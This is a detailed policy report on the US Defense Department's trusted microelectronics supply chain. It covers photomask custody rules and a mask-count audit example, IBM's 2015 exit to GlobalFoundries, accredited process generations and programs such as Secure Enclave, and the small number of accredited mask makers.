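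Coleman's panel gave examples of suitable controls, which it labelled "notional" and which are not DMEA's rules. For classified work, the examples were design on a classified network, cleared staff overseeing the handling of wafers and masks, and packaging inside a secure room. For sensitive but unclassified work, the panel suggested a procedure for scrapped wafers, separate storage of data with controlled access, and a restriction to US persons where export controls applied. For ordinary commercial work, it suggested only the industry's usual vetting, training and computer security.

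### From the layout file to a finished mask

The customer's design team holds the radar chip's layout until it hands the file to the foundry. The Trusted Access Program Office does not describe a receipt for this handover or a check that the file arrived unchanged. Secret data must travel over an approved communications system or by a physical method permitted for Secret material.

The foundry then alters the file to prepare it for mask-making. According to Muldavin, its staff first check that the shapes obey the design rules. They add test and alignment patterns in the narrow strips between the dies, and adjust the customer's shapes to compensate for distortions that printing will introduce. Finally, software breaks the shapes into simple pieces that the mask-writing machine can draw.

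The file that reaches the machine therefore differs from the one the customer released. Comparing the two directly would flag thousands of legitimate changes, and a malicious one could go unnoticed among them. To show that nobody added anything improper, the foundry needs a record of each version, who made it and which rules the software applied. DMEA requires accredited suppliers to have a system for controlling versions, but neither its notice nor Chesebrough's outline of accreditation specifies what records to keep for mask data.

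Each step can also leave a copy behind. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding*, the government-wide rules for classified information, applies the same controls to copies as to originals and requires holders to make only the copies they need. Contractors must destroy duplicates as soon as practical. If the intermediate files count as working papers, staff must also date and mark them, and destroy them when they are no longer useful. After 180 days, or when it leaves the site, a working paper needs the same markings as a finished document.

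The design data goes next to the mask shop, which may belong to the foundry or to another company. Toppan Photomasks and GlobalFoundries (2019) announced that Toppan would supply masks that GlobalFoundries had been making at its own shop in Burlington, Vermont. After such a change, the foundry has to send its design data to another company and receive the masks back. For a classified order, the foundry may send the data only to a cleared mask shop that needs it for the job, and must pass on the government's instructions about what is classified. If it sends physical material, the security agency must also have approved the shop's storage.

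The shop writes each mask individually. A beam exposes the pattern in a light-sensitive layer, and etching transfers it to a film of chrome on glass. Inspectors compare the result optically with the incoming data and look for defects. Muldavin's description of inspection covers accuracy and cleanliness but not the shop's records of who handled the mask.

A rejected mask is as sensitive as a good one, because a plate that fails over a single speck of dust still shows the entire layer. The shop has to guard the reject until it repairs or destroys it. Federal rules require classified information to be destroyed so completely that no one can recognise or reconstruct it. The listed methods are burning, shredding, pulping, melting, mutilation, chemical decomposition and pulverising. Several are plainly meant for paper. The rules do not mention masks, but crushing the plate or stripping off the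 pattern chemically would be more practical for glass and chrome.

Outside the American program, Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) certified a mask shop in Dresden, a joint venture of GlobalFoundries and Toppan, in November 2023. The certificate, valid until 1 August 2025, covered processing design data, making masks, and cleaning and repairing masks returned by customers (BSI, 2023). A separate company, Deutsche Telekom Security, carried out the evaluation. The certificate shows that an outside evaluator can examine a mask shop's security, including its handling of returned masks, which the American documents barely mention.

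### Moving and storing the masks

The radar chip needs about 30 masks, within the range of 21 to 73 that Muldavin gave for different designs and technologies. When they are ready, the shop packs them for the foundry. Under the government-wide rules, a Secret item travels in two layers of packaging that hide the contents and would show signs of tampering. The inner layer carries both addresses and the classification. The outer layer must not reveal that the contents are classified. The recipient checks for tampering, confirms the contents and acknowledges receipt.

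This receipt is the strongest custody record that the federal rules require for a Secret mask, because the sender and recipient can check their entries against each other. A dishonest employee at one company would find it hard to change both entries.

The mask shop can use an approved overnight delivery company within the United States if the service tracks packages automatically and cleared staff receive them. The delivery company does not need a clearance. It may not carry classified communications-security material, so masks for a cipher chip might have to travel another way, such as with a courier. A contractor's courier is a cleared employee who keeps the package in their possession throughout the trip. The contractor takes an inventory before the courier leaves and again when the courier returns, and the courier carries a copy. Airport security staff may X-ray the package but normally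 may not open it.

A foundry must keep Secret masks in a government-approved container, a vault or a secure open storage area. For open storage, a cleared employee must inspect the area every four hours, or the area must have an alarm that someone responds to within 30 minutes. Contractors must also check at the end of each working day that everything classified is locked up, but the rules exempt continuous 24-hour operations. This exemption would cover a chip factory that never stops, so such a factory depends more on knowing which mask is in which machine and who can reach it.

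In the panel's example, cleared staff might supervise the movement of masks between storage and the printing machines. This is less strict than requiring a clearance for everyone in the building, which would be difficult in a commercial factory with thousands of employees.

The foundry has to keep the prototype mask set while the customer tests the first chips and then for as long as production orders continue, and the masks leave storage many times. GlobalFoundries regularly checks masks for particles, scratches and static damage, and periodically audits its mask shops, according to its *Mask Services*. The company describes both as quality measures, and they could reveal a damaged mask but not necessarily that someone has made a copy.

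If a damaged mask goes back to the shop for cleaning or repair, the foundry and the shop should repeat the packing, receipt and inspection steps in both directions. The foundry also has to confirm that the returned mask is the one it sent and has the same pattern.

### Wafers, scrap and finished chips

The records become much more detailed once printing starts. Muldavin showed part of a factory log for a small batch of wafers. For one printing step, the log listed the mask's identifier, the batch number and the machine. The mask's identifier began with "MPW", probably for multi-project wafer, so several customers may have shared the mask. The log also gave the length of each wait, including one of 24.5 days. When staff split a batch of twelve wafers into groups of ten and two, the system recorded which numbered wafers went into each group.

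GlobalFoundries collects about 12 terabytes of such factory data a day, and a wafer can go through more than 950 detailed steps. The company needs the data to find the causes of defects, but it is also useful for tracking custody. If investigators suspect a mask, they should be able to use the log to find every wafer printed from it. Someone who finds a suspicious chip and knows which wafer it came from could also trace the masks that the factory used.

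Some wafers are scrapped before they are finished. Muldavin distinguished measurements that leave a wafer fit for further processing from those that make it unusable. Engineers analyse some wafers inside the factory before scrapping them, and scrap others and send them outside for analysis. In Muldavin's example, a wafer can carry about 400 chips, so one wafer taken from the scrap bin could give an enemy laboratory hundreds of samples, some of them nearly complete.

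That is presumably why Coleman's panel chose a wafer scrap procedure as one of its examples, though it did not describe the procedure. A useful one would record each scrapped wafer's number, how far the factory had processed it, who removed it and who saw it destroyed. The number of wafers started should then equal the total delivered, scrapped or still in the factory, with wafers at an outside laboratory counted separately until someone returns or destroys them.

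Before shipping, the foundry tests the patterns in the strips between the dies. These tests show whether the wafer is within manufacturing limits, but not whether the customer's circuit works. For a shared run, supplying loose dies is more secure because a whole wafer would give each customer copies of everyone else's design.

The radar chip's wafers go next to an accredited packager, which cuts them into dies, mounts the dies and sends them to an accredited tester. Each company takes custody from the one before it and needs the same clearance and receipts as the foundry. Failed dies need as much protection as failed masks, because a chip that runs too slowly for a radar still contains the radar's circuit. The packager and tester can compare the number of dies on the incoming wafers with the numbers packaged, rejected and destroyed.

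These last stages deserve at least as much attention as the masks. Coleman's panel, which assessed advanced, highly automated factories, rated the risk of tampering as high in packaging and testing but only medium to low in mask and wafer making. That differs sharply from the Defense Science Board's 2005 warning about mask data. The chain of custody in the trusted order ends when the customer signs for the finished chips and the weapons program becomes responsible for them.

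### Whether anyone counts the masks

Masks carry identifiers, as GlobalFoundries' log shows, and the factory can link each mask to the wafers printed with it. It is less clear whether an auditor regularly checks the masks a shop wrote against those stored or destroyed.

The industrial security rules describe something close to such an audit, but only for Top Secret material. A contractor that holds Top Secret items must:

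- number each one in a series;
- appoint officials to control access and keep records;
- record every transfer through a continuous system of receipts;
- take an inventory once a year;
- have two authorized people destroy an item, and keep the destruction record for two years.

DMEA's notice covers trusted masks up to the Secret level. For Secret material, the contractor needs an "information management system" and a way to verify that it holds the material only for an authorized government purpose. The contractor chooses the system's design. The government-wide rules require records of inventory, copying and disposal only when other measures are not enough to deter and detect unauthorized access. A foundry could therefore comply with the federal rules for Secret material without counting its masks every year.

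DMEA may well ask for more. Chesebrough listed internal and external audits among the accreditation requirements, and Coleman's panel praised the program's use of independent assessors who work alongside the supplier. Neither described an assessor counting masks, and the published material contains no results from such a count.

The public terms do not settle who owns a mask, and DMEA's notice contains no term on ownership. A customer on a dedicated run buys what the Trusted Access Program Office calls "the entire reticle space", but that is not clearly the same as buying the mask. Ownership is harder to determine on a shared run, because several customers have paid for parts of the same plate.

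When a classified contract ends, the contractor must return any information that the government supplied or that the contract lists as deliverable. It may keep copies for two years unless the government objects. TAPO describes its deliverables as dies or wafers, so the contractor might not have to return a mask. After two years, however, a contractor without permission to keep classified material must destroy everything it received or generated under the contract, including any masks, unless the government has declassified it or asked for it back.

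Contractors have good reason to ask for more than two years, because a weapon may stay in service for decades. They must justify the request, but for Secret material they need to give only the general subject and the approximate number of documents, so a request could apparently cover "about 30 masks". It is unclear when the two years begin. If they begin when TAPO's foundry contract ends, possibly as late as 2033, a mask could stay in storage long after its last use. These rules do not apply to unclassified masks, and DMEA's notice sets no period for keeping masks or data.

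**Destruction.** Destroying Top Secret material requires two people and a written record. A Secret mask must be destroyed so that nobody can reconstruct its pattern, but the rules don't require a certificate. A contract could require one, and a careful supplier would want one anyway to protect itself if a mask went missing.

The factories keep their own production logs. Neither TAPO nor DMEA mentions a central list of masks on its public pages or in the 2023 notice. To find every mask for a given chip, an investigator would have to ask the companies that made, stored and repaired them.

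The wider industry has not filled the gap. SEMI, a trade association for the chip industry, began work on a standard for recording chain of custody as goods pass between companies, but decided to build agreement among companies and other standards bodies first. For circuit boards, IPC's *Trusted Electronic Designer, Fabricator and Assembler Requirements* (2020) includes sections on traceability records, serial numbers, the destruction of scrap and repeat orders. Coleman's panel recommended giving each chip a permanent identifier and entering it in a secure database as early as practicable. This would help expose counterfeit chips but would not reveal whether an extra mask had been made.

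### Illustration: an order for 30 masks

This example uses invented numbers to show which entries should balance if a mask shop and a foundry keep complete records.

The foundry orders a set of 30 masks, numbered 1 to 30. Inspectors at the mask shop reject two of them. Mask 7 has a stray spot of chrome. The shop removes it, and the mask passes a second inspection. Mask 19 has a missing line that the shop cannot repair, so the shop destroys the mask and writes a replacement, 19R.

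| Entry | Record kept by | Masks or plates |
|---|---|---|
| Blank plates issued to the order | Mask shop | 31 |
| Masks written, including 19R | Mask shop | 31 |
| Masks rejected at inspection (7 and 19) | Mask shop | 2 |
| Rejected masks repaired and accepted (7) | Mask shop | 1 |
| Rejected masks destroyed (19) | Mask shop | 1 |
| Masks shipped | Mask shop | 30 |
| Masks received and stored | Foundry | 30 |

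An auditor can make four comparisons:

- Blank plates issued should equal masks written: 31 = 31.
- Rejected masks should equal those repaired plus those destroyed: 2 = 1 + 1.
- Masks written should equal those shipped plus those destroyed: 31 = 30 + 1.
- Masks shipped should equal masks received: 30 = 30.

Now suppose the shop's log shows both rejects as destroyed. That leaves 29 of the 31 masks, but the foundry has signed for 30. Either someone recorded a destruction that never took place, or the shop wrote a mask it did not record. The auditor would need to see the repair record for mask 7 or find out where the extra mask came from.

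The auditor has to match identifiers as well as totals. If the shop destroyed 19R by mistake and shipped the defective mask 19, every sum in the table would still be correct.

Tracking continues while the foundry uses the set. If two masks go back for cleaning, the foundry should have 28 in storage and receipts for the other two. When production ends and the foundry destroys the set, the records should show 31 masks written and 31 destroyed, including the one the shop destroyed at the start.

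Some kinds of theft and sabotage would go undetected even if the count balanced perfectly. Someone could copy the data files and have masks written at a different factory, and no plate would be missing from this one. A maliciously altered mask still counts as one mask, so an inspector has to compare its pattern with data that the customer has approved. The records also depend on the honesty of the people who make them. Coleman's panel thought it reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not subverted the manufacturing process, but "impossible to prove" that they had not.

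## 2014 to 2026: IBM's exit and access to advanced chips

IBM announced in October 2014 that it planned to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, and the deal closed in July 2015. The factories were losing money. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015), Andre Gudger, then the Pentagon official responsible for the health of the defense industry, recalled that IBM expected to lose $750 million a year by keeping them. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, as Coleman noted. GlobalFoundries had plants in the United States but belonged to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment fund.

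The Pentagon risked losing its only source of advanced trusted chips, and its contract gave it no way to stop the sale. IBM was about two years into a second contract, which again ran for one year at a time with ten yearly options. At the October 2015 hearing, Representative Jackie Speier asked why the government had accepted such short terms for something so important. Kristen Baldwin replied that IBM had been the only bidder in an open competition and would not offer longer terms. Gudger added that the government had no legal power to make a company stay in a business that was losing money. A longer contract might have given the Pentagon more influence over the terms of the sale, but IBM would still have wanted to leave.

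The Defense Science Board had warned the Pentagon about the problem in 2005, and one congressman pointed out that the trade press had carried rumours of a sale for more than three years. Mak told the House Armed Services Committee in a written answer that the Pentagon had known of the risk for about a decade and began to act on it only when IBM announced the deal.

### How GlobalFoundries kept the trusted work

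The sale voided the clearances at both IBM plants, so the government had to approve the new owner before trusted work could continue. In written answers to the House Armed Services Committee, Gudger and Baldwin described several temporary arrangements:

- The government transferred IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries U.S. 2, the American subsidiary that took over the plants.
- The Defense Security Service, as DCSA was then called, gave the plants an interim facility clearance. Because of the foreign ownership, it added rules on visitors, exports and joint business ventures.
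- DMEA gave them an interim accreditation as trusted suppliers.
- An IBM business unit that was not part of the sale continued to oversee security.

Many of the same people kept making the same chips with the same processes. The contract required the plants to remain trusted suppliers until 31 March 2016 and assured access to IBM's technologies until June 2017, with an option to extend.

The Pentagon also made plans in case the arrangement failed. On 13 November 2015 it asked the armed services, the NSA and the spy satellite agency to set aside money in their 2018 to 2020 budgets for lifetime buys, in which a program orders every chip it expects to need before production ends. The Pentagon worked with GlobalFoundries to transfer some processes to DMEA or other foundries, and began expanding DMEA's ability to make custom chips. A new domestic source for the 65 to 45 nanometre range would have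 cost roughly $500 million to $2 billion.

Among the witnesses, Gudger was comfortable that supply would continue until 2017, but Mak was not convinced that it would last even another year. Gudger was right about the short term, since GlobalFoundries kept the trusted work. But the Pentagon had replaced one sole supplier with another, and the new one could also be sold. Press reports in 2015 suggested that Chinese investors were interested in GlobalFoundries. As a cleared contractor, its American subsidiary had to report any potential foreign takeover of its cleared sites. The Pentagon would then have had notice and could have objected during the government's review of foreign investments.

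### What GAO found, and the Pentagon's answer

GAO had examined the program before the sale was complete. Its auditors read the Pentagon's policies, analysed data on the use of trusted suppliers and interviewed officials at the agencies involved. They also interviewed three leading defense contractors, chosen from the usage data. The Pentagon classed parts of their April 2015 report as sensitive, so Mak's testimony is the fullest public account of it.

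In August 2014 the program had 63 trusted suppliers besides IBM, and 15 of them could make wafers. None of the 15 offered processes finer than 90 nanometres, the level at which GAO considered a process leading-edge. Industry officials told GAO that customers had made minimal use of the other suppliers, mainly because those suppliers lacked IBM's technologies. GAO did not publish the usage data.

GAO then looked for a replacement for IBM among foreign factories, advanced American-owned factories and the other accredited suppliers, but found none that could replace it soon. Intel and Samsung both ran advanced factories in the United States, but neither was in the program. Defense contractors said that even if another supplier existed, moving to it would take years and cost millions of dollars or more. Designers would have to rework each chip's layout for the new process, pay for new masks and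 test the chip again.

Speaking for the Pentagon at the hearing, Baldwin said its network had 72 accredited suppliers offering 153 services, and that many companies considered accreditation a commercial advantage. Suppliers had also reported more interest in trusted services since the 2012 instruction. This does not contradict GAO's findings, because a supplier of older chips can be useful to many programs without being able to replace IBM. Baldwin agreed that relying on a sole source was "not a good risk posture".

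The Pentagon gave conflicting estimates of the cost of losing the former IBM plants. Gudger told the House Armed Services Committee that the total would exceed $1 billion, but a later written answer from Gudger and Baldwin put it roughly in the hundreds of millions. Neither estimate came with a calculation, though the second accompanied a survey of programs that used the plants through TAPO. The survey found 139 such programs, of which 120 required trusted services. The other 19 apparently used the contract only for access to an advanced foundry that would accept small orders.

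The Pentagon commissioned a study of how to replace what IBM had provided. A table in the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Ensuring Access to Trusted State-of-the-Art Microelectronics* (2016) lists its six recommendations. The first was a second supply chain for chips of 45 nanometres and below, which would rely on trusted masks, mask authentication and designs that resist tampering. The others were:

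- split manufacturing for some less advanced chips;
- a new source of silicon-germanium chips, which IBM had also made;
- research into alternative factories for small, secure orders;
- continued support for the accredited suppliers;
- new policy on how to establish trust.

By May 2016 the Pentagon had adopted some of these and requested money for them in its 2017 budget. The institute complained that the request contained no "insurance policy" in case GlobalFoundries left the business too. The institute had worked for the Pentagon on this subject for years and was arguing for more spending on it, but the gap it described was real.

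### The widening gap

In 2017 the program's one advanced foundry could make trusted chips only at 32 nanometres and above, according to *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017). The Pentagon hoped to have access to leading-edge processes at several factories by 2019, through techniques that would make any foundry safe to use.

In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process for commercial reasons and concentrated on 14 and 12 nanometres. Gudger had told Congress three years earlier that bringing a factory up to date cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and that few companies could earn that back. Pentagon orders were too small to influence the decision, although it affected what the Pentagon could order from the company.

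DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process on 31 March 2023, Coleman's panel reported. The process runs at the company's main American factory, in Malta, New York, which had not belonged to IBM. The factory received Category 1A, the grade that allows classified work. According to Semiconductor Digest, DMEA's director, Nicholas Martin, said the accreditation would give the Pentagon the most advanced process for custom chips available from any accredited supplier. The Pentagon had agreed in 2022 to pay $117 million for 45-nanometre chips made there.

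In October 2024 the chip maker onsemi received the same grade for the former IBM plant at East Fishkill, which it had bought from GlobalFoundries. The plant now makes power chips and image sensors on 300-millimetre wafers, and onsemi described it as the only one of its kind in the United States, according to I-Connect007. Weapons need both, but neither replaces the advanced logic chips IBM once made.

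The table below compares the finest accredited process with the finest in commercial production. The accredited figure for 2015 is based on the assumption that the former IBM plants had the same limit as in 2017. The last column shows how long chips of the accredited generation had been on sale, counting 12 nanometres as a refinement of the 14-nanometre generation, which Intel introduced in 2014.

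| Date | Finest accredited process | Finest commercial process | Age of the accredited generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 32 nm | 14 nm | about 6 years |
| July 2017 | 32 nm | 10 nm | about 7 years |
| March 2023 | 12 nm | 3 nm | about 8 years |
| Late 2026 | 12 nm, as far as is known | 2 nm | about 12 years |

The names of recent processes are marketing labels that no longer measure any part of a chip, so a process's age is a better guide than its nanometre figure. The Malta accreditation moved the program forward by two generations, but this mostly kept the gap from growing, and the gap has since widened again. In August 2026 Design & Reuse published news that the Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest foundry, had finished developing a 1.6-nanometre process and would begin mass production in the fourth quarter.

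Many military chips do not need the newest process. The Pentagon told the House Armed Services Committee that finer processes help most in radar, electronic warfare, drones and equipment that soldiers carry, where space and electricity for computing are limited. Moving to a finer process can make analog circuits perform worse.

The newest process does matter for some systems. John Young, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, said at the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies seminar that a planned communications satellite, later cancelled, would have weighed 300 or 400 pounds more with older chips. The contractors intended to use current ones and seek waivers from some of the requirements for trust and radiation resistance. Young also said that the money spent on foundries in his time generally bought chips "a generation or two behind" commercial ones. The program's lag therefore began well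 before IBM left.

### Secure Enclave and the search for finer processes

Coleman's panel found that, as of August 2023, the Pentagon had no plan of record for accrediting any process more advanced than 12 nanometres. The panel thought the older style of accreditation, which depends on people with security clearances watching the work, was incompatible with the most advanced factories because machines do most of the handling there.

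The Pentagon's main effort since then has been with Intel. In September 2024 the government awarded the company up to $3 billion for the Secure Enclave program, according to Intel (2024). The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip making, and was separate from the $8.5 billion announced for Intel's commercial factories, Manufacturing Dive reported. The Pentagon oversees the program, which is meant to create capacity to make the advanced chips the armed forces need, according to *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024). In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, paid for partly with the Secure Enclave money.

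Secure Enclave follows RAMP-C, a Pentagon program that ran from 2021 to July 2026. RAMP-C paid Nvidia and other companies to run test chips on Intel's 18A process, which competes with the 2-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung (James, 2026, *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*). In its last phase, defense contractors had early versions of their own products made and tested. Intel (2026) presented this as preparation for making such chips in volume under Secure Enclave.

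Intel has also designed a chip called Starfire for the US government to use in space. *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* (James, 2026) reports that it combines processor sections made on 18A with a graphics section made on an older process, Intel 3. Starfire is based on Panther Lake, one of Intel's commercial laptop processors, so the laptop product bears much of the design cost.

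DMEA does not appear to have accredited 18A. Intel called the process a "trusted source" of chips when it announced the end of RAMP-C, but did not mention accreditation. The Trusted Access Program Office names only GlobalFoundries as its contract foundry and says that other sites, including factories, are under review. The finest accredited process therefore still appears to be 12 nanometres, although DMEA may have accredited a finer one without announcing it. If 18A is not accredited, a weapons program that needs a custom chip made on it would have to use the rule's exception for cases where no trusted supplier is available.

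Secure Enclave could also repeat the problem of 2004, because Intel, like IBM then, describes itself as the only American company able to do the work. Intel has struggled to attract outside customers to its foundry business and signed the first one for its 18A process only in November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Intel's own products give its factories more volume than IBM's had, which makes a sudden exit less likely. Still, military orders alone could not keep such a factory open. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) argued that the Pentagon's access depends on incentives that keep at least one advanced, high-volume commercial foundry in the United States for the next 10 to 20 years.

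DMEA signed a new contract with GlobalFoundries in September 2023, the third in a row to span ten years, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. GlobalFoundries (2023) announced that the government may spend up to $3.1 billion under the contract, but that the first order was for $17.3 million. Prices are fixed and the government can vary how much it orders, according to Edwards (2023), in *GlobalFoundries Secures $3.1B DOD Microelectronics Supply Contract*. The contract's options run to 2033 and are yearly, as they were with IBM.

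### How much the Pentagon uses trusted suppliers, and what it pays

Coleman's panel found in 2023 that the vast majority of the Pentagon's chip purchases do not go through trusted suppliers. Most of those purchases are of off-the-shelf chips, which the rule does not cover. The panel also found that some custom chips did not use the accredited flow, which is harder to explain. It did not say how many, or whether someone had approved an exception for each.

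Baldwin told the House Armed Services Committee that the government paid contractors about $65 million a year for trusted services. That is less than 2 percent of the $3.6 billion that the Defense Science Board very roughly estimated for all military chip demand in 2004. The share could be somewhat higher, because the $65 million may not include chips that weapons makers bought directly from accredited suppliers. The 2023 contract would allow the government to spend an average of about $310 million a year but does not require it to.

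The Pentagon has put far more money into developing new ways to obtain secure chips. Its Trusted and Assured Microelectronics program, which ran RAMP-C, received $593 million in fiscal year 2021 and more than $1 billion in 2024, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*.

Baldwin gave Congress two examples of what a trusted chip cost in 2015. A chip of 3 by 4 millimetres could cost less than $290 from a dedicated prototype run, or more than $3,300 from a shared run on an advanced process. Because both the kind of run and the process differ, the figures do not show which of them made the second chip so expensive. Baldwin said a commercial customer ordering similar quantities from the same foundry would pay about the same. If so, small orders explain most of the price and security adds little, but the Pentagon published no comparison to support Baldwin's claim.

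At the leading edge, design costs more than the chips. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer, cited an estimate of more than $300 million to design one custom chip for a 10-nanometre process. That is more than $30,000 per chip if 10,000 are made, and more than $3,000 per chip if 100,000 are made. Hamilton said few military programs could afford it, which is why many turn to commercial chips and lose the protection of the trusted flow. The National Academies found that attempts to spread this cost by pooling orders from several programs had largely failed, and that even an increase from 10,000 to 100,000 units would not be enough.

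No public figures show how much time the trusted flow adds to an ordinary order. The known delays come from waiting for a process to qualify. GlobalFoundries could take export-controlled work on its 14-nanometre process from 2020, but DMEA did not accredit the process until March 2023. A program developing a chip for military GPS receivers could not get the technology it needed from accredited or export-compliant factories. Coleman's panel reported that the program spent more than two years arranging access elsewhere.

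## 2016 to 2026: the few accredited mask makers

A trusted order needs an accredited mask shop. In January 2016, DMEA's list of 71 sites included 37 that could design chips but only two that could make masks: GlobalFoundries in Burlington, Vermont, and Photronics in Allen, Texas. Photronics is an American company that makes masks for other companies' chip and display factories.

DMEA accredits mask data parsing as a separate service. Photronics held this accreditation at Allen too. In Vermont, IBM held it, having sold its chip business to GlobalFoundries six months earlier. GlobalFoundries therefore needed another company to prepare the data for any trusted mask it wrote there.

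A later DMEA list, almost certainly from October 2016, has the same entries for masks. Its heading is dated 21 October 2017, but the year is probably a misprint, because the map at the end is dated 17 October 2016 and the archived copy's address points to the same month. The list also names Cypress Semiconductor as the owner of the Minnesota chip plant, which SkyWater took over in 2017. The last firm evidence that the Quebec and Sydney sites were accredited therefore dates from October 2016.

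Eight sites joined between the two lists. Six of them only designed chips, and the other two did packaging and post-processing. By September 2023 the program's 83 sites held a total of 193 accredited services, according to Chesebrough. The Trusted Access Program Office links to the current list, where a buyer can check a mask shop's status before ordering.

The table shows the sites that matter most to the program's mask supply.

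| Site | Company | Trusted mask work | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington, Vermont | IBM | Data parsing, accredited in 2016 | Still listed in October 2016 |
| Burlington, Vermont | GlobalFoundries | Mask making, accredited in 2016 | Sold mask-making assets in 2019 |
| Allen, Texas | Photronics | Data parsing and mask making, accredited in 2016 | Expanding in 2026 |
| Boise, Idaho | Photronics | Mask making, trusted according to Photronics | Makes the company's most advanced chip masks |
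| Round Rock, Texas | Tekscend (formerly Toppan) | Accreditation unconfirmed | Expanding in 2026 |

### What it takes to run a mask shop

Some chip makers run a captive mask shop, which makes masks for their own factories and rarely for anyone else. Merchant mask shops, such as those of Photronics and Tekscend, sell to many chip makers. Photronics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report, for the year to October 2025 describes how work has moved between the two. As mask-making machines became more expensive, many chip makers closed or sold their captive shops because they had too little work to keep the machines busy. Some of the remaining captive shops then invested faster than the merchants to reach the newest processes, and captive shops again supplied most of the market. More recently, work has been moving back to the merchants.

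Mask-making machines are a large expense even for a specialist. Photronics spent $188 million on plant and equipment in fiscal year 2025 and planned to spend about $330 million in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Photronics Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Few companies make the machines that write and inspect masks, and some machines take a year or longer to arrive. Photronics also buys its blank plates mainly from Japanese and South Korean suppliers, so an American-owned mask shop can still depend on foreign materials.

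The merchant photomask market is concentrated. Photronics names nine competitors, and its finance chief, Eric Rivera, told investors that Tekscend had a larger share of the chip mask market than Photronics. Photronics had about 636 customers in 2025, but the five largest provided half of its revenue.

Small military orders cause less trouble for a mask shop than for a foundry, because a foundry earns its money by printing many wafers, while demand for masks depends mainly on the number of new designs. Photronics' chief executive, George Macricostas, says in the company's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that one mask set for an advanced process can add a couple of million dollars or more to a quarter's revenue.

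The military produces few chip designs. In 2005, the Defense Science Board estimated at least 50 or 60 new critical chip types a year. At 30 masks each, that is 1,500 to 1,800 masks, spread over many processes. The estimate is old and leaves out replacement masks, but it suggests why no company would build an advanced mask shop for this work alone. Military designers are also turning to programmable chips, which don't need new masks for each design. Photronics lists a general shift to such chips as a business risk.

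Photronics has a few fixed-price contracts with the US government, which do not provide a significant part of its revenue. We can't tell from these contracts how much trusted work it does, because a foundry or broker may order the masks, and Photronics would then have no government contract for them.

Trusted work also has to fit into a fast commercial operation. Customers sometimes need the first few masks of a set within 24 hours of sending the design data, and Photronics ships many orders within one day to three weeks. If a trusted customer needs masks that quickly, the shop still has to apply its access controls and keep its custody records.

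### GlobalFoundries sells its Burlington mask assets

In August 2019 GlobalFoundries agreed to sell mask-making assets at Burlington to Toppan Photomasks, a subsidiary of Japan's Toppan Printing, and to buy its masks from Toppan for several years. The companies' joint statement appeared in Vermont Business Magazine's *GlobalFoundries transfers photomask services to Japanese firm*. GlobalFoundries wanted the floor space for making wafers. The companies said nobody at Burlington would lose a job.

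The companies planned to move the machines to Toppan's sites around the world over the following months. Toppan's factory in Round Rock, Texas, would gain capacity and new capabilities, and some advanced machines would go to the two companies' joint mask shop in Dresden. Shilov (2019), in *GlobalFoundries Sells Off Photomask Assets to Toppan*, reported that the sale included intellectual property as well as machines.

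The Pentagon thus lost one of the two mask makers on the 2016 lists. The accreditation did not automatically transfer with the machines, because DMEA accredits a service at a particular site. In their statement, the companies did not mention trusted masks or explain who would make them. As with IBM's exit four years earlier, a supplier's sensible commercial decision left the program with a gap to fill.

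The Dresden shop already made advanced masks for GlobalFoundries, but it was not an obvious replacement because it was on neither of DMEA's 2016 lists. GlobalFoundries and Toppan Photomasks (2018) had announced that the shop, which they owned equally, supplied the GlobalFoundries factories in Dresden, Singapore and Malta, New York, so at least some of Malta's commercial masks had been coming from Germany. Malta later became the program's most advanced accredited factory. Without an accreditation in Dresden, it needed another source for its trusted masks.

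In its 2023 notice for the new foundry contract, the Defense Microelectronics Activity required trusted masks already qualified for production on every listed process, from 130-nanometre silicon-germanium to transistors in the 12 to 16 nanometre class. GlobalFoundries won the contract that September. Photronics and Toppan were the most likely mask suppliers, but their factories could not all cover the same range.

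### Boise and the most advanced trusted masks

The Pentagon had started paying for more advanced trusted masks before the Burlington sale. The National Academies noted in 2016 that the government had begun to invest in new trusted photomask capabilities. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017) describes a project called Trusted Mask Trust Approach, which was to pay for staff and operations at a new secure mask-making line at an existing commercial supplier. The line would handle work classified up to Secret, for processes as fine as 14 nanometres.

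The Office of the Secretary of Defense allotted the project $2 million for fiscal year 2017 and planned the same amount for each of the next five years, or $12 million in all. One advanced mask set can cost roughly $2 million today. The Pentagon could spend so little because it was adding security to a shop whose commercial customers already paid for most of the machines.

That shop was probably Photronics' factory in Boise, a commercial site that makes advanced masks. It was missing from both 2016 lists, and Photronics now describes it as trusted. If so, the Pentagon was paying for trusted 14-nanometre masks about six years before DMEA accredited a factory that could use them. The masks would have suited the second supply chain that the Potomac Institute proposed in 2016.

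In August 2025 Photronics announced that it had installed a multi-beam mask writer at Boise, the first in production at an American merchant shop. An ordinary electron-beam writer draws the pattern with one beam, while a multi-beam machine uses many at once and finishes complex masks sooner. The company said the machine would support both trusted government work and commercial orders. By December it was in full production, and more than 20 customers had approved it for their masks.

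On the December 2025 earnings call, Macricostas told investors that Photronics was the only US-headquartered company that could make trusted masks. He called Boise the "only commercial high-end U.S. trusted mask facility", according to MarketBeat.

The company's annual report supports the technical part of this. Photronics counts chip masks as high-end if they serve processes of 28 nanometres or finer. Boise is its main research site for chip masks and is now working on 7 nanometres and below. DMEA's 2016 lists confirm that Allen was trusted but are too old to confirm Boise's accreditation, so the evidence for that is the company's own statement. Photronics has a commercial interest in making the statement, but DMEA and the company's customers could easily check it.

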